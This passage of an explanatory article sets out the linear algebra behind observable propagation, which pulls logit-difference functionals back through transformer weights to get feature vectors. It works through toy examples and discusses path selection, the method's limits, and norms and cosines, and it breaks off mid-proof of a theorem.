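# Linear functionals and feature vectors as a mathematical framework for transformer activations

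## What are a transformer's activations, and what is a linear functional?

Large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and gives a score to every possible next word. The network's intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations. What these numbers mean emerges from training, and nobody decides it in advance. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out afterwards what the network computes with them.

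A linear functional turns a list of numbers into a single number by taking a fixed weighted sum, such as "the score for 'she' minus the score for 'he'". Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) use linear functionals in a method called observable propagation. The method starts from a weighted sum of a model's output scores that represents some task, then uses the model's weights to find the matching weighted sum at an earlier layer. The coefficients of that earlier sum form what they call a feature vector. Following the method requires a little linear algebra and an understanding of how a transformer processes a token.

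### One token's path through a transformer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An embedding matrix, W_E, assigns each token a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running activation at that token's position. The residual stream's length stays the same throughout the network and ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

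The network then applies a stack of layers, each normally with an attention part and an MLP part. Each part takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back in. The residual stream after any layer is therefore the sum of the original embedding and every attention and MLP output so far (*Surrogate Fidelity*, 2026). According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the residual stream at the start encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, it contains what the model needs to predict the next token.

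Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the residual stream. Each head determines which tokens to take information from and what information to take.

The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines how much weight the head gives each position. The head uses a matrix W_QK to compute a score for each position up to and including the current one, based on the activation at that position and the activation at the current position. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what the head takes from each position, by multiplying the activation there by a matrix W_OV. If the head gives weight 0.8 to the token "Mary" and 0.2 to the token "the", its output is 0.8 times W_OV applied to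 the activation at "Mary", plus 0.2 times W_OV applied to the activation at "the".

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times the length, whose entries are the layer's neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, such as GeLU, which leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones to almost zero. A second matrix brings the result back to the length of the residual stream.

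Before an attention or MLP layer uses the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales it to a standard size. LayerNorm, one version of this step, subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. RMSNorm, a common alternative, does not subtract the average. After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This gives one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

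### Which of these steps are linear?

A map f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for any two inputs, and f(cx) = c·f(x) for any number c. Multiplication by a fixed matrix meets both conditions. The function y = 2x + 3 does not, although it is called linear in school mathematics because its graph is a straight line. Doubling x from 1 to 2 takes y from 5 to 7, not to 10. A linear map followed by the addition of a constant is called an affine map.

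Transformers contain many affine steps, because many layers add a learned constant, or bias. Some models add one at the end, so the logit for token i is w_i·h + b_i, where h is the final activation, w_i is the token's row of W_U, and b_i is its bias. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) uses this form. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that we can make an affine map linear by appending an entry that always equals one to the activation and storing the bias as an extra column of weights.

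| Step | Linear in its input? |
|---|---|
| Embedding | Yes |
| Adding a layer's output to the residual stream | Yes |
| Multiplying by W_OV | Yes |
| Computing attention weights | No |
| A whole attention head | Only with the attention weights held fixed |
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Affine at most, and only with the divisor held fixed |
| MLP | No |
| Unembedding | Yes, or affine if there is a bias |
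| Softmax on the logits | No |

Attention fails the test because the activations enter twice, once in the weights and once in the content. Suppose we double every activation for the head above, which has weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and ignore normalisation. Each attention score grows fourfold because it is a product of two activations. The softmax then changes the ratio between the weights from 4 to 1 to 256 to 1, making them about 0.996 and 0.004. The head now copies almost entirely from "Mary", so its output has not simply doubled.

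Elhage and colleagues deal with this through a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run records every attention weight, and the second uses those recorded weights instead of computing new ones. In an attention-only model, ignoring normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. However, the analysis no longer covers the QK circuit. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze attention weights in the same way in *Circuit Tracing*, and they note that their graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it.

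Normalisation can be handled similarly. Doubling an activation also doubles its spread, so LayerNorm's output barely changes, whereas a linear map's output would double. Dividing by the spread is the only step that isn't linear or affine. Subtracting the average is linear, and applying the learned weights and constants is affine, so if we fix the divisor at its value for one input, LayerNorm becomes an affine map. Ameisen and colleagues freeze these divisors too.

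MLPs are harder to analyze because the function between their two matrices is nonlinear, and Elhage and colleagues concluded that they could not carry their linear analysis through it. This is a big exception, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Ameisen and colleagues get around it by training a more interpretable substitute for the MLPs. Dunefsky and Cohan instead replace the MLP with its best linear approximation near a chosen input. The matrix of that approximation is the Jacobian, which lists how fast each output changes as each input changes. The approximation is accurate for small changes around the chosen input, but its accuracy further away has to be measured.

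### Linear functionals, transposes and pullbacks

A linear functional is a linear map whose output is a single number. Sheldon Axler's lecture slides *Duality, part 1* give the example φ(x, y, z) = 4x − 5y + 2z. Every linear functional on lists of numbers multiplies each entry by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. This is the dot product of the input with the list of coefficients, so φ is the dot product with (4, −5, 2). Picking out the third entry of a list of three numbers is also a linear functional, with coefficients (0, 0, 1), and so is averaging the entries.

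The linear functionals on a vector space form its dual space. We can add functionals and multiply them by numbers, so the dual space is also a vector space, and it has the same dimension as the original. A functional on activations with 1,000 entries has 1,000 coefficients, so both are written as lists of 1,000 numbers. They are still different kinds of object and transform differently under a change of coordinates, which matters when asking whether a direction used to read a concept can also be used to write it.

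A functional φ on the output space of a linear map T gives a functional on the input space if we apply T first and then φ. In Axler's notation, T has a dual map T′ with T′(φ) = φ∘T, where ∘ means "after". Weisstein's *Dual Map* describes φ as a functional that "pulls back" from the output space to the input space, and the result is the pullback of φ along T.

For a matrix the pullback is easy to compute. The transpose of a matrix W, written W^T, has the rows of W as its columns. If n holds the coefficients of a functional on the output, then

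n·(Wx) = (W^T n)·x

for every input x. The coefficients of the pullback are W^T n.

For example, suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens and final activations with two entries. Let the final activation be x = (3, 1).

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit at x = (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| she | (2, 1) | 2·3 + 1·1 = 7 |
| he | (1, 3) | 1·3 + 3·1 = 6 |
| they | (0, 1) | 0·3 + 1·1 = 1 |

The functional "she minus he" has coefficients n = (1, −1, 0), and applying it to the logits gives 7 − 6 = 1. Multiplying n by the transpose of W_U pulls the functional back to the activation space. Here that means subtracting the "he" row of W_U from the "she" row, which gives (2, 1) − (1, 3) = (1, −2). The dot product of (1, −2) with the activation (3, 1) is 3 − 2 = 1, so we get the same answer without computing the logits.

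The same procedure works for earlier steps. Suppose x = Mu, where u = (2, 1) is an earlier activation and the matrix M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so x = (3, 1). The transpose of M has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and it sends (1, −2) to (1, −1). The dot product of (1, −1) with u is again 2 − 1 = 1. The functional passes through the transpose of the last matrix first and then the transpose of the one before it, because the transpose of a product reverses the order of its factors. Axler's *Duality, part 2* gives this rule as (AC)^T = C^T A^T.

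If a step is affine, with output Wx + b, the same calculation gives (W^T n)·x + n·b. The second term is the same for every input, so it cancels when we compare the readings of two inputs.

In a real model, n has one coefficient for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, and its pullback has one for each entry of the residual stream. Observable propagation covers how to choose n to represent a task and how to pull it back through the model's attention heads and MLPs.

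### Logit differences and probabilities

Researchers often use the difference between two logits to measure what a model predicts, and it may seem odd not to use probabilities, which are easier to interpret. The reason lies in the softmax. The probability of token t is P(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s), where z_t is its logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Taking logarithms gives log P(t) = z_t − C, where C is the logarithm of that sum. C depends on every logit in a nonlinear way, but it is the same for every token, so it drops out of a difference:

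log P(a) − log P(b) = z_a − z_b.

The difference of two logits is a linear functional on the logits, and it equals the left side, which is the logarithm of the probability ratio P(a)/P(b). *Surrogate Fidelity* uses the same cancellation to study models whose weights are private, since a company's interface may return log-probabilities for a few tokens but not C.

In the toy model, "she" has a probability of about 0.73 and "he" about 0.27, and their ratio is e^1, or about 2.7. Doubling the activation to (6, 2) doubles the logit difference to 2 but raises the probability of "she" only to 0.88. If instead the logit of "they" rises from 1 to 7 while the logits of "she" and "he" stay the same, the probability of "she" drops to 0.42, but the ratio between "she" and "he" stays at 2.7. *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) similarly shows that raising one logit slightly and lowering another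 by the same amount changes the probabilities of all other tokens, unless the two tokens were equally likely to begin with.

A single logit is also a linear functional, but its value means little on its own, because adding 10 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. The difference between two logits doesn't change under such a shift, or under anything else that raises both equally. In the toy model, a component that adds (2, 1) to the activation raises the logits of both "she" and "he" by 5 and leaves their difference at 1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends logit differences partly for this reason. In its example, a model has to choose between the names Mary and John, and some components raise the logits of both.

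The same guide gives a further advantage: because the residual stream is a sum, each component's output adds its own term to the logit difference, so one can read off how much each attention head or MLP contributed directly. The guide qualifies this with "up to layer norm". The final normalisation comes between the residual stream and W_U, so the contributions add up exactly only after one fixes its divisor.

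### Where the picture comes from

Before 2021, a writer using the name nostalgebraist applied the unembedding matrix to activations from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. In their 2021 paper, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues multiplied out the weights to separate the contributions of individual heads. They also split attention into its QK and OV circuits, and Dunefsky and Cohan took their description of attention from that paper. Elhage and colleagues said that most of the mathematics was not new and that their contribution was using it for reverse engineering. They worked on very small models, with at most two layers and no MLPs.

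The idea that a feature corresponds to a direction predates transformers and goes back at least to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the idea a definition that later work adopted. A representation is linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. They also showed that small trained networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. In one example, five rarely active features share two dimensions and point to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a functional that gives 1 when only one feature is fully active gives about 0.31 when only its neighbour is fully active. *Towards Worst-Case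 Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) traces sparse autoencoders back to this work. These are networks trained to recover such overlapping features from real activations.

These two papers use "linear" to describe different things. The 2021 paper uses it for steps of the network's computation, such as the OV circuit or the unembedding. The 2022 paper uses it for how features combine to make an activation, and stresses that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. A pullback depends only on the first kind of linearity, because W^T n exists for any matrix W, whether or not it lines up with a concept a person would recognise. Whether models represent concepts as directions is a separate, empirical question.

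## How does a task become a feature vector?

Dunefsky and Cohan published observable propagation at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 and describe the method as needing almost no data. A researcher using it still has to choose a functional to represent the task and which parts of the model to pull that functional back through.

### Writing a task as an observable

An observable is a linear functional on a model's logits. The name comes from quantum mechanics, where observables are linear operators that represent measurable quantities. Dunefsky and Cohan study the functional itself, for example by comparing two functionals before running the model on any text, whereas other researchers used logit differences to score their experiments.

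Let e_t be the list of coefficients with a 1 for token t and a 0 for every other token. The observable that measures the preference for "she" over "he" is then n = e_she − e_he. Dunefsky and Cohan's examples include the following.

| Task | Observable |
|---|---|
| Subject pronouns | " she" minus " he" |
| Object pronouns | " her" minus " him" |
| Gender bias about occupations | three stereotypically female occupations minus three stereotypically male ones |
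| Political party | " Democrat" minus " Republican" |
| Python or C code | "):" minus ") {" |

The spaces at the start of these words are part of the tokens, because the vocabulary usually has separate entries for a word after a space and the same word at the start of a line.

In the last row, unlike the others, the two tokens stand in for a property of the whole text. In Python, "):" typically ends the first line of a function, and in C the same place usually has ") {". Dunefsky and Cohan use the resulting feature vector to classify code as Python or C, not to predict which of the two tokens comes next. Only an experiment can show whether such a stand-in works.

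An observable can include any number of tokens, as the occupations example does, but it adds their logits, not their probabilities. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) scores multiple-choice tests by adding the logits of equivalent tokens, such as "a" and "A", and reports many cases where combining them changes the top answer. Its illustration, however, adds probabilities, and the two sums can favour different answers. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.50, "a" 0.01, and "B" and "b" 0.10 each, adding probabilities favours the first answer by 0.51 to 0.20. Adding logits corresponds to multiplying probabilities, and the products are 0.005 and 0.010. The observable e_A + e_a − e_B − e_b therefore equals ln 0.5, or about −0.69, which favours the second answer. Similarly, one very unlikely occupation can pull down the total for its whole group.

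A logit difference also picks up influences that have little to do with the task. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) gives the example of prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. Parts of the model that store facts about animals affect the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers, but so do parts that favour common words. The paper suggests including matching prompts with "smaller" in place of "bigger", so that the effect of word frequency cancels on average. This correction comes from the prompts, since a feature vector computed from the weights alone picks up everything that favours one animal's name over the other, whatever the question.

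### The feature vector of one attention head

For a purely linear model with output Wx, the feature vector of an observable n is the pullback W^T n. An attention head is not linear as a whole, but its OV circuit is. Suppose the head gives position i the attention weight a_i, and the activation there is x_i. The head then adds a_i W_OV x_i to the residual stream for each position it attends to. These terms stay in the residual stream up to the unembedding matrix. Leaving normalisation aside, the effect of x_i on the observable is a_i times

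n·(W_U W_OV x_i) = ((W_U W_OV)^T n)·x_i.

The head's feature vector is therefore y = (W_U W_OV)^T n. It doesn't include the attention weights, so the same vector applies to every position and every prompt. The head's direct contribution on a given prompt is the sum of the dot products y·x_i, each multiplied by its attention weight.

For example, suppose the unembedding matrix has the row (2, 1) for " she" and (0, 1) for " he". Subtracting the second row from the first pulls the observable back to (2, 0), so the observable depends only on the first entry of the final activation. If the head's OV matrix has rows (0, 1) and (0.5, 0), its transpose has rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0) and sends (2, 0) to the head's feature vector, (0, 2).

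Now suppose the head attends entirely to a token with activation x = (3, 1).

| Direction | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | The OV matrix sends (3, 1) to (1, 1.5). The logits are 2·1 + 1·1.5 = 3.5 for " she" and 0·1 + 1·1.5 = 1.5 for " he". | 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 |
| Backward | The dot product of (0, 2) with (3, 1) is 0·3 + 2·1. | 2 |

The backward calculation covers all inputs at once. It shows that only the second entry of x affects the pronoun through this head, and that raising this entry by 1 raises the logit difference by 2. With an attention weight of 0.8 on the token instead of 1, the increase would be 1.6.

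### Paths through several heads

A head can also affect the output indirectly, by writing something to the residual stream that a later head then moves to another position. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition. They describe the pair as a virtual attention head, because two linear movements of information combine into a single one, with the product of the two OV matrices as its own OV matrix. If W_1 belongs to the earlier head and W_2 to the later one, the feature vector for the path is

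(W_U W_2 W_1)^T n = W_1^T W_2^T W_U^T n.

A longer path has one more matrix for each additional head.

Suppose the head above comes after an earlier head whose OV matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The transpose of this matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so it sends the later head's vector (0, 2) to (2, 2). The earlier head also has a direct path to the output, for which we apply the same transpose to (2, 0) and get (2, 0). With an input activation of (1, 2), the dot product is 6 for the path through the later head and 2 for the direct path. We then multiply each dot product by the attention weights along its path. If these are 0.5 in the earlier head and 0.8 in the later one, the two-head path contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 6 = 2.4 and the direct path contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1.

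A head's feature vector for a task depends on the path. The earlier head responds only to the first entry of its input on the direct path, but to both entries on the indirect path. Analyzing only the direct path would have missed the second entry's influence and most of the head's effect.

### Algorithm 1

Dunefsky and Cohan's Algorithm 1 extends this to paths that include nonlinear layers. It takes an observable n and a computational path, which is an ordered list of the components that information passes through. It works backwards from the output, updating a single vector y.

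1. Start with the coefficients of the observable, so y = n.
2. Pull y back through the unembedding matrix by replacing it with W_U^T y.
3. Take the last component on the path. If it is an attention head, replace y with W_OV^T y, using that head's OV matrix.
4. If the component is a nonlinear function f, such as an MLP, choose a point x_0 and replace y with the gradient of y·f(x) at x_0.
5. Move to the component before it and repeat until the start of the path. The final y is the feature vector.

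In step 4, y·f(x) is a single number for each input x, and its gradient lists how quickly that number changes with each entry of x. At x_0, the gradient equals J^T y, where J is the Jacobian of f at that point. Step 4 therefore repeats the operation in step 3, using the layer's linear approximation near x_0 instead of a weight matrix. The gradient rule also covers normalisation steps on the path.

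The feature vector for a path with an MLP depends on x_0, the point at which the gradient is taken. Suppose an MLP has one neuron, which computes x_1 − x_2 and outputs zero if the result is negative. The MLP multiplies the neuron's output by (3, 0) and adds the resulting vector, f(x), to the residual stream. If y = (2, 0), then y·f(x) is 6 times the neuron's output. At x_0 = (3, 1), the neuron is active and the gradient of y·f(x) is (6, −6). At x_0 = (1, 3), the neuron is off, the gradient is (0, 0), and the MLP seems to have no effect on the task. Dunefsky and Cohan use activations from a few prompts as x_0.

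*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) applies this algebra to neural networks in general, and its vectors also depend on the input. A list of coefficients u selects a score, such as the logit of one class, and the pullback is W(x)^T u. The matrix W(x) represents a map that is linear for a fixed input x but changes with x, so each input has its own vector. Observable propagation avoids this for attention heads by keeping the attention weights outside the vector.

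Algorithm 1 is also closely related to backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients. Backpropagation from the observable to an early activation would add together the effects of every path, including those that change the attention weights. Algorithm 1 computes the part of this sum that comes from one path, holding the attention weights fixed.

### Choosing the paths

The algorithm takes the path as given, but a real model has too many paths to examine them all. Dunefsky and Cohan ran their experiments on GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has 24 layers, each with a 16-head attention part and an MLP part. A path can pass through or skip each of these 48 parts, so there are 2^48 paths, or about 280 trillion, without counting the heads separately.

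Dunefsky and Cohan find the ones that matter with path patching, a technique from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). It needs pairs of prompts that differ in what the task depends on. For pronouns, a pair could be the same sentence with a woman's name and with a man's. To measure how one attention head affects the output through a later component, the procedure in *Interpretability in the Wild* first runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. It then runs the original prompt again, replaces the earlier head's output with the one from the other prompt, and holds all other heads at their original values. This gives what the later component would compute if only its input from that head changed. The procedure inserts this result in a last run and measures how much the logit difference changes.

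Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the technique to any set of paths. They rewrite the network as a tree in which every path has its own copy of the input, so each copy can come from either prompt. This makes the definition exact, but the tree grows with the number of paths. Dunefsky and Cohan use a greedy search to measure individual paths without building the tree. They first test the components that write directly to the output and keep the k paths with the largest effects. Then they extend each path backwards by one component, test the longer paths, and again keep the best k.

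GPT-Neo-1.3B has about 8.3 million paths through exactly three attention heads in different layers. A greedy search with k = 5 would test fewer than 4,000 candidates for each pair of prompts: 384 heads in the first round, and at most 1,840 and 1,760 extensions in the next two.

The search can also miss important paths. If two earlier heads send opposite signals through the same later head, the signals may cancel. The later head will then seem unimportant in the first round and drop out, so the search will never test either of the longer paths. A short list of paths may leave out much of the behaviour even if every path on it is real. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard explanation of how a two-layer, attention-only model continues a repeated sequence of text. On their scale, 0% means doing no better than assuming the relevant heads don't matter, and 100% means matching the model's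 loss on every example. The simplest set of paths scored 28.2%, and adding paths through first-layer heads that read from the same token raised the score to 48.6%.

The method needs no training set, but it still depends on data because the search uses a handful of prompts to choose which path to examine. For an attention-only path, the feature vector itself is computed entirely from the weights. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the definition of a behaviour, and warn that an explanation accurate on one dataset will not generally carry over to another. For instance, a path that matters for sentences about friends may matter much less in a legal document. Its feature vector would still be correct for that path, but it would describe a minor part of what the model does with the document.

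### Comparison with methods that learn from activations

Most other ways to find a feature vector start from activations instead of weights. Researchers can train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on labelled activations, such as those at women's and men's names, and use its coefficients as the feature vector. The difference-in-means method averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other. Both methods find directions that separate the groups, but the model may not use those directions for the task.

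In the toy head example, suppose the average activation is (3, 1) at women's names and (1, −1) at men's names. The difference in means is (2, 2), which gives the two entries equal weight. The head's feature vector is (0, 2), because only the second entry affects the pronoun through this head. A probe could rely on either entry or both, since each separates the names well. A direction can therefore classify the names very well and still be partly irrelevant to how this head affects the pronoun.

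A probe can look for information anywhere in an activation, including information that affects the output through a path nobody thought to examine. It also doesn't need an output token that matches the concept. Observable propagation only identifies what one path reads from the activation for one observable.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, but researchers have to train them on many activations. An SAE learns a long list of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Nothing in its training ensures that later layers use these directions, whereas a pullback comes from the weights that later layers apply. Dunefsky and Cohan discuss this difference in terms of "ground-truth features", meaning those that the model itself computes with.

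This argument is strong for paths made up only of attention heads, because once we know the attention weights and normalisation factors, the dot product gives exactly what the path contributes. It is weaker for MLPs, where the vector can depend on the choice of x_0. An exact vector also need not correspond to a meaningful concept. For example, the observable "banana minus Tuesday" has a feature vector for every head in the model, and each is as exact as the one for pronouns. A vector is "ground truth" here because it links an activation to an output that the researcher chose.

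SAEs can also be combined with pullbacks. In *Case Studies in Reverse-Engineering Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Dunefsky and colleagues started from the activation of an SAE feature instead of a logit difference, and pulled it back through MLPs and attention heads. In a two-layer model, they wrote one second-layer feature in terms of the first-layer SAE features and found that it depended on many of them. They suggest that the model's internal connections may not be sparse, or that the training of the SAEs may be at fault. The SAEs described each layer with a few active features, but they did not yield a similarly short description of how one layer's features produce the next layer's.

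### Which tasks fit badly?

The form works best when the task is a choice between two single tokens at a known position. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), almost all mechanistic interpretability work is on tasks with single-token answers.

Answers longer than one token are harder to handle because the model produces them one token at a time. A common workaround is to score only the first token, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) does for multi-token country names. This fails if the answers share their first token. If a tokenizer splits "South Korea" and "South Africa" after "South", the observable for the first token is e_South − e_South, which is zero.

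Scoring the whole answer doesn't give a linear functional either. Take two answers with two tokens each, a_1 a_2 and b_1 b_2. The log-probability of the first answer is

log P(a_1) + log P(a_2 | a_1),

where the second term is the log-probability of a_2 once the model has read a_1. When we subtract the same expression for the other answer, the softmax constants for the first tokens cancel as usual. Those for the second tokens don't, because one comes from a run in which the model has read a_1 and the other from a run in which it has read b_1. What remains depends on every logit in two separate runs, and in a nonlinear way.

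Researchers often change the metric in such cases. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses logit differences for tasks where the right and wrong answers are single logits, and probability differences for its other tasks. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* describes two ways to score a long answer, one token by token and the other over the whole sequence. Both methods use the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Neither probabilities nor KL divergences are linear in the logits, so they aren't observables. One could instead pull back the gradient of either at a particular output, but the starting coefficients would then differ from prompt to prompt.

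Other tasks have no natural pair of tokens. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tests 41 language models on 192 passages in which a character may not know that an object has moved. The score compares the log-probabilities of the words for the object's old and new locations, such as "box" and "basket". This is an observable for any one passage, but another passage may need other words, so no fixed n covers the task. One could compute a feature vector for each pair of words and look for something the vectors share, but each vector would also reflect the difference in meaning between its two words, which has nothing to do with beliefs. Properties such as honesty or the quality of an argument are harder still, since they may not make any particular next token more likely.

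A researcher can get around this by choosing stand-in tokens, as Dunefsky and Cohan did for Python and C, or by starting from a functional on internal activations. The SAE case studies started from a feature that at first seemed to respond only to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark. Dunefsky and colleagues pulled this feature back to the token embeddings, which gave every token in the vocabulary a score for how strongly it should activate the feature. An unrelated Hindi character had a high score, and it did activate the feature. The method can therefore find something new without starting from output tokens, but a researcher first has to find a suitable internal functional, which in this case required a trained SAE.

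A feature vector gives only a partial account of tasks that depend on which token a head attends to, because it leaves out the QK circuit, which determines attention. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Nathan" and later continues with "N". To predict "athan", a model can use an earlier head to mark the token "athan" as "preceded by N". A later head, known as an induction head, attends to the marked token and copies it. The later head's feature vector shows that attending to "athan" would raise the logit for "athan", just as attending to any other token the head copies would raise the logit for that token. It doesn't show how the head finds the right token, which is the hard part of the task. Dunefsky and Cohan acknowledge this limitation of their method.

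Adding more OV matrices to the path wouldn't help. Elhage and colleagues distinguish V-composition from cases where an earlier head changes a later head's queries or keys. Those changes affect the attention pattern, and we can't reduce them to a virtual head that moves information. An attention score has the form x_q^T W_QK x_k, where x_q is the activation at the current position and x_k is the activation at the position it might attend to. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either activation if the other stays fixed. For a fixed x_k, it is a linear functional of x_q with coefficients W_QK x_k. We could pull this functional back through earlier layers in the usual way, but the result would be specific to one token in one prompt.

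Several later methods deal with attention directly. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses this linearity to divide attention scores among features in the query space, and measures how much of a score the features leave unexplained. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these interactions to graphs of a model's computation. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) is closer to observable propagation because it also starts with directions for the answer tokens, but it divides each head's importance into query, key and value shares. These methods describe attention with pairs of features, one at each position, whereas observable propagation uses a single vector.

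## What do the norms and angles of feature vectors tell us?

Observable propagation describes a task on a given path with a single vector, so we can compare tasks by comparing their vectors before running the model on any text. To do this, Dunefsky and Cohan use the dot product y·x (the reading of a feature vector y on an activation x), the length ‖y‖, and the coupling coefficient C.

| Quantity | Formula | What it estimates |
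|---|---|---|
| Norm | ‖y‖ | How large the readings of y tend to be |
| Cosine similarity | y_1·y_2 / (‖y_1‖ ‖y_2‖) | Whether two tasks read the same thing from an activation |
| Coupling coefficient | C(y_1, y_2) = y_1·y_2 / ‖y_1‖² | How much the reading of y_2 rises when the reading of y_1 rises by 1 |

The formulas use only the feature vectors, but the estimates in the last column also depend on which activations the model produces. These estimates are reliable if activations have no preferred direction, but real activations often have one.

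### Norms

The reading y·x = ‖y‖ ‖x‖ cos α depends on the lengths of the feature vector y and the activation x, and on the angle α between them. If we don't know where activations point, we should expect the typical size of a reading to grow in proportion to the feature vector's length. For example, if x has length s and is equally likely to point in any direction in d dimensions, the readings of y average zero and have a standard deviation of s‖y‖/√d.

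Researchers can use the norms of feature vectors to rank attention heads for a task from the weights alone. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, the ranking for pronouns agreed with path patching on three of the top four heads. Norms are comparable between heads for the same observable but not directly between observables, because multiplying an observable by 2 doubles the norm of its feature vector without changing the task.

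Normalisation also affects the comparison. Suppose two heads respond identically to normalised activations, but the residual stream has length 10 before one head and 100 before the other. Pulling a vector back through the normalisation step divides it by roughly the length of the stream, so the later head's vector will be about a tenth as long, even though both heads' readings are the same size. Dunefsky and Cohan found that the length of the stream varied widely between layers of GPT-Neo-1.3B. They therefore multiply the norm by an estimate of the input's length when a path starts with a normalisation step.

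Even with this correction, a longer feature vector can give smaller readings if activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, if the first entry of the activation has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second has one of 3, the feature vectors (10, 0) and (0, 2) give readings with standard deviations of 1 and 6, even though the first vector is five times longer. A head with a long feature vector also contributes little if it rarely attends to the tokens that matter.

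Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows a similar problem in a trained one-layer model. It multiplies out the weights to get the direct effect of each input token on each logit, which amounts to pulling a single logit back to the token embeddings. For the token "IN", the largest of these effects is on "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training data. Other parts of the model push the logit for "utions" down so strongly that this large weight has almost no effect on the output, about a thousand times less than the most influential weights from the same token. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Some large weights were informative, such as those for a feature that responds to Chinese text, where the largest weights pointed to sensible continuations. A large norm is therefore a reason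 to investigate a head, but the head's effect still has to be measured.

### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two feature vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so the scale of the observables doesn't affect it.

Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/√d, which is 0.022 for the 2,048 dimensions of GPT-Neo-1.3B. We should therefore expect a cosine near zero by default, and it isn't evidence that a model has learned to separate two concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) cites an earlier argument for this point and also notes that cosines depend on the choice of inner product.

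High cosines are more informative. Dunefsky and Cohan compared the feature vectors for subject and object pronouns in each attention head. The four heads with the most similar vectors had cosines between 0.9352 and 0.9882. They also compared the feature vectors for the subject pronoun and occupation observables, along paths that start with the same two heads. The cosine was 0.966, and they conclude that the model uses the same features to predict pronouns and occupations from a name.

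Paths that share heads can produce similar feature vectors for almost any pair of tasks. Suppose two observables have perpendicular feature vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), at some point in the network. If an earlier head has an OV matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), pulling the vectors back through it gives (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. This correctly describes the path, which mostly passes on the first entry of its input. But most other observables would end up near the same line, possibly including ones unrelated to either task. To test whether a high cosine reflects a similarity between the two tasks, one could pull several unrelated observables back through the same heads and see how similar their vectors are.

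### The coupling coefficient and Theorem 2

Cosine similarity indicates how closely two readings vary together, but not how much one changes with the other. The coupling coefficient estimates this amount. For example, if a name makes a head favour "she" over "he" by one more logit, the coefficient estimates how much more the same head will favour "her" over "him". Theorem 2 of Dunefsky and Cohan gives the conditions under which the estimate is exact.

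**Theorem 2.** Let x be uniformly distributed over all activations with length s and reading x·y_1 = k. Then the expected reading of y_2 is

E[x·y_2] = k (y_1·y_2) / ‖y_1‖² = k C(y_1, y_2),

and its maximum and minimum are

(‖y_2‖ / ‖y_1‖) (k cos θ ± sin θ √(s²‖y_1‖² − k²)),

where θ is the angle between y_1 and y_2.

Dunefsky and Cohan prove the expected value through the average squared distance from a point to a sphere, but there is a shorter way. Any activation with x·y_1 = k has the form

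x = (k/‖y_1‖²) y_1 + u,

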